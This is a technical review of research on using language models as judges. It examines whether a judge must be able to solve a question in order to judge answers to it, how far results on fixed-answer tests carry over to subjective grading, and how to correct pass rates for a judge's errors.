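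Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure and cite Collot and colleagues in support, although Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges. The recommendation is still reasonable for a preference benchmark with ties, because an agreement rate that drops ties leaves out the cases that are hardest for a judge. But a kappa of 0.48 is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the 2023 data, people agreed with each other on 63% of first-turn comparisons when ties counted, which is a kappa of about 0.44. By that standard, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

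## Whether a judge must be able to solve the question

An answer key shows how many verdicts are wrong but not why. The judge may have compared the responses badly, or it may not have known the answer to the question. To tell these two causes apart, testers need to know whether a judge must be able to solve a question before it can judge responses to it.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. A judge that compares two responses also has only two candidates to choose from, so it would be right half the time by guessing.

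The other hypothesis is that a judge that isn't given the correct answer has to solve the question itself. The final answer to a Web of Lies question is "Yes" or "No", and the word alone doesn't show whether it is right. The judge can follow the reasoning in the response, but it needs to get each step right itself to notice a mistake.

The hypotheses differ most on questions that the judge can't solve. If checking an answer is easier than solving the question, the judge should still pick the right response fairly often. If judging requires solving the question again, it should do no better than guessing.

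### The first tests, in 2024

Tan and colleagues had four models try to solve the JudgeBench questions and compared the results with their scores as judges. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of questions solved, followed by the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
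| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

The published row for Llama as a solver seems to have the reasoning and mathematics scores swapped, so the table above switches them back. A score of 67.86% equals 38 of the 56 mathematics questions, but no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions gives that percentage.

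Three of the four models had overall judging scores within two points of their solving scores, and the four models ranked in the same order on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that the abilities to judge and to solve are highly correlated. But the overall scores are close partly because differences between subjects cancel out. GPT-4o judged nine more mathematics questions correctly than it solved, and six fewer coding questions. All four models did better as judges than as solvers in mathematics, although Llama did so by only one question. All four did worse as judges in coding, by 14 to 38 points.

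Tan and colleagues suggest that mistakes are easier to spot in mathematics than in code. Another possible reason is that two correct programs can look very different. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can compare its answer with the final answers in the responses, but a judge that has written its own program still has to work out what the other two programs do.

Similar scores don't mean that solving and judging are equally hard. Someone who guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time, while a judge that guesses can score anywhere from 0 to 50% on JudgeBench, depending on how often its verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped. The judges were also prompted to write their own answer before comparing the responses, so they were solving the questions too.

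*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) tested pointwise judgment by having GPT-4 Turbo judge whether single answers to competition mathematics problems and zebra puzzles were correct, without a reference answer. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as each person's nationality and hobby. The last column shows the error rate from always giving the same verdict, using whichever verdict produces fewer errors.

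| Questions | Writer | Answers that were right | Answers judged right | Judge's error rate | Constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 64% | 38% | 46% |
| AMC 12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56% | 43% | 39% | 44% |
| SMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 59% | 35% | 29% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 53% | 29% | 41% |
| AIME | GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 36% | 21% | 14% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 7% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
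| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 68% | 42% | 38% |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34% | 52% | 46% | 34% |

In five of the eight rows, GPT-4 Turbo made more errors than the constant verdict. On the hardest questions, it mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. The figures imply that it accepted 58% of its own wrong answers to zebra puzzles and 48% of Claude's. On the AIME, it erred only by accepting wrong answers.

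White and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The question sets are small, and the study doesn't check whether the judge misjudged the same questions it failed to solve. The researchers also expect exceptions when a problem is hard to solve but easy to check, and when the judge is given the right answer and so doesn't need to solve the problem.

The scores in both tests are out of date, since the best judges now get more than 90% of JudgeBench pairs right. Later studies compared solving and judging question by question, which neither test did.

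### Misjudging a question that the judge can solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, define the solve-to-judge gap as the probability that a model misjudges a pair of answers given that it solves the question. They measured it for 12 open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, eight of them trained as judges. The pairs came from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. Averaged over the three sets, the models' gaps ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%.

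In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is therefore (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this on its own, but as a judge it praised a response that halved the 4 and got 2 + 2 = 4, and it rejected the response that got 10.

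Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of the GPQA questions correctly, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 71% of its right answers were guesses. A lucky guess hardly helps a model judge other responses, so Qwen's 44.5% gap on GPQA is weak evidence of how well it uses what it knows. MATH is better evidence because it has no options to guess from, and the gap there was still 33.7%.

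The gap also needs a comparison with the questions that the judge failed to solve. Sun and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from their other figures. If a model solves a share S of the questions, judges a share J correctly and has a gap g, then its judging accuracy on unsolved questions is

(J − S(1 − g)) / (1 − S).

The table gives judging accuracy on solved questions first and on unsolved questions second.

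| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% / 57% | 66% / 68% | 56% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% / 59% | 75% / 68% | 63% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 83% / 60% | 93% / 94% | 76% / 42% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the judges' accuracy on questions they had failed to solve was between 42% and 60%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the view that judging an answer requires solving the question again. On MATH, their accuracy on such questions was between 68% and 94%, so they often recognised a correct solution that they had failed to find.

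But one failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. DeepSeek solved 91% of the MATH problems and would probably solve some of the others on a second try, especially with the right answer in front of it. Its 94% is also based on only about 45 problems. Testers could separate the two hypotheses by having the judge attempt each question many times and looking at the ones it never solves.

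On MATH, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B judged responses equally well whether or not it had solved the problem. It solved 66% of the problems. If it had solved those problems again while judging, picked the matching responses, and guessed on the rest, it would have been right about 83% of the time, but its actual accuracy was 67%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when they are evaluating responses.

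To reduce the gap, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before judging, with half of the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. The average gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%, but rewarding only the solution increased it to 44.5%, so training a judge to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, since the untrained model's prompt did not ask for a solution.

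### The judge as a hidden solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the second hypothesis into a mathematical model with three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c and doesn't depend on the response.
2. When its answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts a response if it matches the judge's own answer and rejects it otherwise.

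The judge accepts a right response whenever its own answer is right, which has probability c. It accepts a wrong response only if it has chosen the same wrong answer. Its answer is wrong with probability 1 − c, and a wrong answer matches the response with probability 1/(k − 1), so it accepts a wrong response with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

The researchers measure the judge by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. When there are only two possible verdicts, AUC is the same as balanced accuracy:

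AUC = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)] = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

For example, suppose a question has four options and the judge solves it 70% of the time. The judge accepts 70% of right responses and 0.3/3 = 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is ½ (1 + 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.80. If it solved the question only 25% of the time, it would accept 25% of both right and wrong responses, and its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. When the answer is free text, two wrong answers rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, which is 0.85 for c = 0.7.

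In practice, different language models often make the same mistakes. If the judge's answer matches a wrong response with probability ρ, the AUC is ½ (1 + c − ρ). A judge with c = 0.4 and ρ = 0.4 has an AUC of 0.5, even though it solves four-option questions much more often than a guesser. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their original formula as an upper limit. Solving questions more often than chance is necessary for a judge to be useful, but not sufficient.

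The same reasoning applies to pairs of responses if the judge picks the one that matches its own answer and guesses when neither does. If its wrong answers always match the wrong response, it never has to guess, and it judges correctly exactly as often as it solves the question. GPT-4o wrote the wrong responses to JudgeBench's knowledge questions, which could be why its scores on them were so close, at 48.7% for solving and 50.7% for judging.

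### How well the prediction held

To test the model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku judge answers written by Haiku. They estimated c by having each judge solve the questions alone.

A judge that gives high scores to any answer to an easy question, without reading it, will have an AUC above 0.5 because easy questions have more right answers. Where they could, the researchers avoided this by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735. They could not do this for GPQA, where each question had only one answer.

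| Questions | Judge | c | Upper limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The measured AUC was below the limit in four of the five cases. This supports Chen and colleagues' model less than it seems to, because a judge that guessed every time would also stay below all five limits. The test is also weak because, by their account, a value above the limit would not refute the model. They say that difficulty may have inflated the AUC, or that the judge may solve questions better when it can see someone else's reasoning.

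The more demanding prediction is that AUC falls to 0.5 when c approaches 1/k. Sonnet's result in research mathematics fits this, since c was only slightly above 0.2 and the AUC was 0.489. Four judges from other developers showed the same pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the mathematics questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On the factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80.

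For these four judges, Chen and colleagues report only AUCs that mix easy and hard questions. Four of the 12 values are above the formula's limits, and two of those four are on factual questions, where difficulty inflates the AUC most. On GPQA, two of the judges solved 37% and 42% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47, so solving some of the questions wasn't enough to make them useful judges.

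Testers who want to use the formula have to measure c carefully. Reasoning models sometimes run out of space before answering, mostly on questions they can't solve. Sonnet was right on 84.0% of the GPQA questions it answered but only 62.6% of all of them. Testers also have to show the judge the text of the chosen option. In an early version of the study, the judge saw only the option's letter, which reduced its AUC to chance.

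Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with one right answer and judges without a rubric or other evidence. They accept that checking is easier when a quick test, such as looking at the units, will expose an error. So the two hypotheses can both be right, for different questions.

### Whether models agree with their own answers

The hidden-solver model assumes that a judge has an answer of its own and sticks to it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply an idea the same way when they write something and when they evaluate it. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and three professional benchmarks.

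For each question, the model first named the concept behind it, such as Bayes' rule. It then wrote something with a specified property and evaluated the result in a separate prompt. In one of the 12 tests, the model changed a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options was right and added "None of the above". For example, it could change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and leave the options at 8 to 11. The model then answered its own question, and the result counted as consistent if it picked "None of the above".

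The study has 3,951 trials covering 491 concepts. Four of the tests concern reasoning, which matters most for judges of fixed-answer questions. The scores are corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, and the last column converts them back to percentages, with chance at 50%.

| What the model had to write, then recognise | Score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 0.66 | 83% |
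| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 0.58 | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 0.79 | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | −0.08 | 46% |

In about one case in six, a model rejected an answer or explanation that it had written to be correct. Some of these rejections may be justified, because the test has no answer key and the first answer could be wrong. Others are probably variation between runs. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 trials five times each, 92% of the results matched the most common one.

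Models were worst at recognising that their own reasoning was incomplete. They may have failed to leave out anything important when they wrote it. Or a judge that already knows the answer may fill in the missing step without noticing, as a hidden solver would.

In all four reasoning tests, the consistent verdict is "yes", so a model that tends to say "yes" will look consistent. Consistency also wasn't a sign of accuracy in a separate comparison using mistakes that doctors had confirmed, where the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. This held only between models, since consistency on a medical concept didn't predict a given model's mistakes on that concept. Ten models are too few to show why, but a model that makes the same mistake when answering and when judging will approve its own wrong answers.

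### When the judge sees the reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer in its prompt does not have to solve the question. It only needs to find the final answer in the response and decide whether it means the same as the reference. Sun and colleagues measured the difference this makes by giving the same judges the same pairs with and without the right answer.

| Judge | Without the answer | With the answer |
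|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 79.4% | 94.4% |
| RM-R1 (32B, trained as a judge) | 81.6% | 96.5% |

Every judge agreed with the key more often when given the answer, and the differences between judges shrank. The range for the six 32-billion-parameter judges went from 66.7–81.6% without the answer to 92.6–96.5% with it. The smaller judges still made many mistakes, scoring between 82.6% and 91.5%, so matching also takes some ability.

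Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, used judges this way to grade answers to puzzles from a website where the person who posts a puzzle also marks the right answer. Nine models each attempted 255 puzzles. A program first looked for exact matches with the reference answers, but it found only 45% to 60% of the answers eventually counted as correct. A judge graded the answers that didn't match exactly. It was given the puzzle, the reference answer, the full solution from the website and the model's answer, and was told to compare the two answers without solving the puzzle.

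The researchers had three judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, grade the same 1,540 answers. The judges agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of them, and Cohen's kappa was above 0.81 for every pair of judges and every model they graded. Switching judges changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. The three judges solved only 60% to 66% of the puzzles themselves. They could still grade GPT-6.1, which solved 75%, although two of them agreed on only 91% of its answers.

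The study has no run without the reference, so it can't show how much the reference contributed. The high omega on Head-to-Tail has the same limitation. Sharma and colleagues point out that all three judges will give the wrong verdict if they all misread an unusually worded answer or if the reference is wrong.

Weaker judges did worse even with the reference answer. On answers from open models, Llama-3.1-8B gave scores 14 points higher than Opus 4.8 did, and Qwen3-14B gave scores 8 points lower.

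The quality of the reference matters too. Sharma and colleagues initially took each reference from the first hidden passage of the website's solution, which was often only a step in the reasoning. For one puzzle, the reference was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", but the correct answer was "TRON". In a check of 50 puzzles, five of these references were wrong. The researchers then had Opus 4.8 extract complete answers from the solutions.

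With fragmentary references, the judge had accepted partial answers to puzzles with several parts. With complete references, GPT-6.1's score fell from 76.0% to 74.8%, and Opus 5.5's fell from 68.9% to 66.1%. The changes were small because the judge could also read the full solution. A judge that saw only the fragment would probably have made many more mistakes. Opus 4.8 had also favored other Claude models by 1.4 points, which fell to 0.3 points with the complete references.

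A judge that follows the reference will also repeat any errors in it. For example, if the reference is JudgeBench's incorrect answer to the hawk question, the judge will reject a correct response, and the tester will count that verdict as right. Without the reference, the judge might expose the error.

### What each prompt measures

The score on a fixed-answer test depends on both solving and comparing, and the prompt determines how much each one matters.

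| Prompt | What the judge has to do | Likely causes of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, verdict only | Check the responses, usually by solving the question without writing out a solution | Can't solve the question, or doesn't use what it knows |
| No reference, own solution first | Solve the question, then compare | Mostly a wrong solution, sometimes a bad comparison |
| Reference shown | Find the final answer and match it | Misreads the response, or the reference is wrong or incomplete |

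When the judge has no reference answer, a high score shows that it can both solve questions like these and judge answers to them. A low score doesn't show which ability is lacking unless the tester also has the judge solve the questions on its own. If the judge fails mainly on questions it can't solve, it needs better knowledge or reasoning, but if it fails on questions it reliably solves, it may need only a different prompt, such as one that asks for a solution first.

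Giving the judge the reference answer isolates its errors in matching responses to that answer, but the test then provides almost no evidence of whether the judge could have found the answer itself. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B judged 51% of pairs correctly without the answer and 75% with it. It misjudged the other 25% even though the right answer was in the prompt, so better knowledge of science would not have fixed those errors.

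## How far the results carry over to other kinds of judging

A judge's score on fixed-answer questions is most useful if it predicts how well the judge handles tasks without an answer key, such as grading essays or advice, or reviewing a long record of an AI agent's actions.

### Arguments for and against

The results may carry over to open-ended responses partly because these can also contain checkable errors, such as a wrong dose in health advice, a wrong date in an essay or a wrong total in an agent's transcript. A judge that accepts a definitely wrong answer to a logic puzzle is also unlikely to find a subtle gap in an essay's argument.

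Scores on reasoning questions with fixed answers are better grounds for rejecting a judge than for approving one. A high score only shows that the judge can find one kind of fault. A low score is a reason for doubt, but it can also mislead. A judge that can't calculate the length of a hawk's path may still notice when a post about Hawaii breaks an instruction to start every sentence with A.

The best argument against carrying the results over is that a judge that can solve a fixed-answer question can score well by looking for its own answer among the responses. That strategy fails when many different responses are acceptable, as with a travel blog post. Other kinds of judging also use different criteria and prompts. Good advice has to suit the person who asked for it, and essay judges usually give grades instead of picking a winner.

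In a long transcript, the fault may be one action among hundreds. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judge a list of the files the agent had skipped, which made a broad question about honesty close to a fixed-answer question.

### The same judges on different tasks

*Reliability without Validity* allows a rough check of whether results on JudgeBench carry over to judging human preferences. Across its 21 judges, kappa on JudgeBench correlates at 0.66 with kappa on MT-Bench's human votes, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.85.

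Most of this correlation comes from the best and worst judges. The two best judges on MT-Bench are also the two best on JudgeBench, and the four worst on MT-Bench also do badly on JudgeBench. Among the 15 judges in between, the correlation is about zero, though noise could be hiding a real relationship because their kappas on MT-Bench are similar. A fixed-answer test can help a tester discard a weak judge, but these results don't support using it to choose between two middling ones.

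Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets. LLMBar is the closest to a fixed-answer test, because only one response in each pair follows the instruction. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain human preferences, and Judge's Verdict contains answers to technical questions, graded on three levels. The table shows the effect of replacing a small judge with a much larger one from the same model family.

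| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger model gained 21.5 points on LLMBar and 6.3 on Chatbot Arena, but scored lower on Judge's Verdict and PandaLM. Those losses are within sampling error, so it may not be a worse judge there, but the results do rule out a gain close to the one on LLMBar. Noisy labels may explain the result on Judge's Verdict, where the best judge already agreed with the labels about as well as people did. On PandaLM, however, the best judge had clear room to improve, with a kappa of 0.753 compared with 0.920 for people.

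### The same responses, different criteria

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) kept the judges and responses the same and changed the criterion. Three people and five model judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Of the three criteria, task quality covered whether the answer met verifiable requirements, and the researchers class the other two as subjective. The table shows correlations between pairs of raters.

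| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

This is the most direct evidence that skill in judging checkable criteria carries over only partly. But it depends on a single checkable criterion, and whether an answer contains invented facts is arguably checkable too.

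On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was wider when judges picked the better of two pieces of health advice, with a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Mukherjee and colleagues have no figure for agreement between people on that task, so part of the gap may be human disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that averaging more judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared view rather than the human one, so a vote among different models wouldn't fix the problem.

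*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from earlier studies, that well-prompted judges in subjective domains are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling". The conflict comes partly from how researchers make the comparison. The average of several raters' scores is less noisy than one rater's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which is above the 0.474 between two people only because the judges were compared with an average.

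A judge's reliability may depend more on clear criteria than on whether the question has a single right answer. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites studies in which judges agreed fairly well with people on essays and short answers when the criteria were explicit, but describes judges' reliability outside such settings as "insufficiently examined".

Research conduct also has explicit criteria. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether models' responses complied with norms of research integrity. They agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, with a kappa of 0.942 overall and 0.846 for prompts with a covert framing. Since two judges can share a mistake, three people also labelled 1,000 of the responses. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.85 and 0.89, so the categories were clear enough to check the judges against human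 labels.

### Stable scores that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how stable judges' scores were and how well they agreed with people's scores on the same responses. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters wrote three responses to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored every response from 0 to 100, and two small judges scored it three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340.

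| Category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the low correlations. Both judges' scores were too high, Llama's by 23 points and Qwen's by 10.

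Qwen comes closer than Llama to being a judge that handles checkable questions and fails on open-ended ones. Its correlation is 0.506 in mathematics, the category most like a fixed-answer test, and 0.132 in writing. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because its correlation in mathematics is 0.026. Each category has only 60 responses, however, and the 95% interval for Llama's correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.28. GPT-2 probably got most of the mathematics wrong, which would leave few differences for a judge to detect, but Qwen's result shows there were some.

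Choi and colleagues also separate stability from agreement with people, using item response theory. In their model, each response has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that the judge gives it a score of at least k under version p of the prompt is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αₚ(θ − βₚₖ)).

Here αₚ is the discrimination for that version, and βₚₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not. The researchers first check whether small changes to the prompt affect how precisely the scores reflect θ. If a judge passes, they compare its distribution of θ with the distribution estimated from human scores. They measure the difference as the average amount the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

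One judge can be steadier than another across prompts and still be about as far from human ratings. On helpfulness ratings, GPT-4o's variation across prompts was 0.08 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.30, but their distances from the human distribution were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.32. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier on text tasks, but their results include exceptions. For example, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was less steady than one with 30 billion on three of five criteria in the same dataset.

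The distance measure can't establish that a judge agrees with people about particular responses. If people rate response A as excellent and B as poor, and the judge does the reverse, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero. Correlations for individual responses avoid this problem. They were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, although the judges' reliability coefficients on images were between 0.80 and 0.96.

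A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested judges on 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Scores from Qwen2.5-32B had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so they weren't random, but they depended on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. When Narayanan replaced a judge of 0.5 billion parameters with Qwen2.5-32B, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. A fixed-answer score can't predict both results, so a tester has to decide whose ratings the judge should match.

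### Responding to the right changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test judges by editing the text they evaluate. They define two measures:

- Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should matter.

Testers need both measures, because a judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that always changes it has S = 0 and R = 1. Most studies of judges report only a measure like S, but RAND's harness also includes edits that should reverse the verdict.

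The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it stronger, such as by deleting "may". Three annotators checked whether each edit made the claim go further, and the researchers kept 246 of 288 such edits. They also kept 96 of 190 edits that should not matter, such as changes of format or word order. They dropped every edit that made the text longer without adding a claim, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the meaning had changed.

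The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher. The seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning they changed their verdicts after about 5% of the edits that didn't matter and about a third of those that did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with R = 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with R = 0.093. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21% of verdicts.

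Part of the low sensitivity comes from the cutoff, because keeping S high makes every verdict harder to change. A judge may also have noticed an edit but not thought it serious enough to change the verdict. Even so, the results show a weakness that a fixed-answer test would miss. Such a test scores only whether the final answer is right, regardless of how confidently the response states it, but in medical advice the difference between "may help" and "helps" can matter a great deal.

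Human preferences aren't always a better standard. Chen and colleagues built a simple program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, and it predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes without understanding the responses.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, the judge doesn't have to be accurate on every response to give a useful pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It reverses the earlier formula for the rate that a judge reports. If a judge with sensitivity t and specificity r passes a share p of the responses, the true share of right responses is

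θ = (p + r − 1) / (t + r − 1).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and passes 62% of responses, the true share of right responses is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. Out of 100 responses, the judge passes 54 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 62. The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 20% of the responses were right, the same judge would pass 34% of them all.

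Lee and colleagues estimate t and r from responses that people have labelled. If there are n unlabelled responses, m₁ labelled right ones and m₀ labelled wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²r(1 − r)/m₀ + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t + r − 1).

In the example, with 1,000 unlabelled responses and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 60% ± 8. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and the tester ignored the judge, the interval would be about 60% ± 7. The correction therefore saves labelling work with this judge only if the tester can reuse the error rates. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they examined for Chatbot Arena would have beaten human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the judge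 to have any advantage.

### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones at the same rates on the new task as in the labelled set, though the share of right responses can differ. If the judge rejects 70% of wrong responses on the new task instead of 80%, a pass rate of 62% means a true rate of 0.32/0.60, or 53%. The interval doesn't account for this risk because it covers only the error from having a limited number of responses.

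Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the error rates. Their test on Chatbot Arena, where the correction reduced the bias for all six models, doesn't address this because they drew the labelled comparisons at random from the same data as the others. The error rates were therefore bound to be similar in both groups.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one judge's specificity in mathematics was 68% for a weak writer's solutions but only 17% for a strong writer's. If the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both writers, and 80% of the strong writer's solutions are correct, it will pass 92.6% of all the strong writer's solutions. Correcting that rate with the weak writer's specificity gives 96.2%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected rate.

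Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
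| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Applying the same error rates to both models turned a small lead for Gemma into a large one for Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval widened to −64 to +53 because the correction divides by J, which was close to zero for Gemma.

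PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of right answers in a labelled sample of each model's responses. It then adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled responses. When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead. The labelled and unlabelled responses must have about the same share of right answers, so testers can't simply reuse labels from an easier task.

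Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing them can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead that didn't exist.

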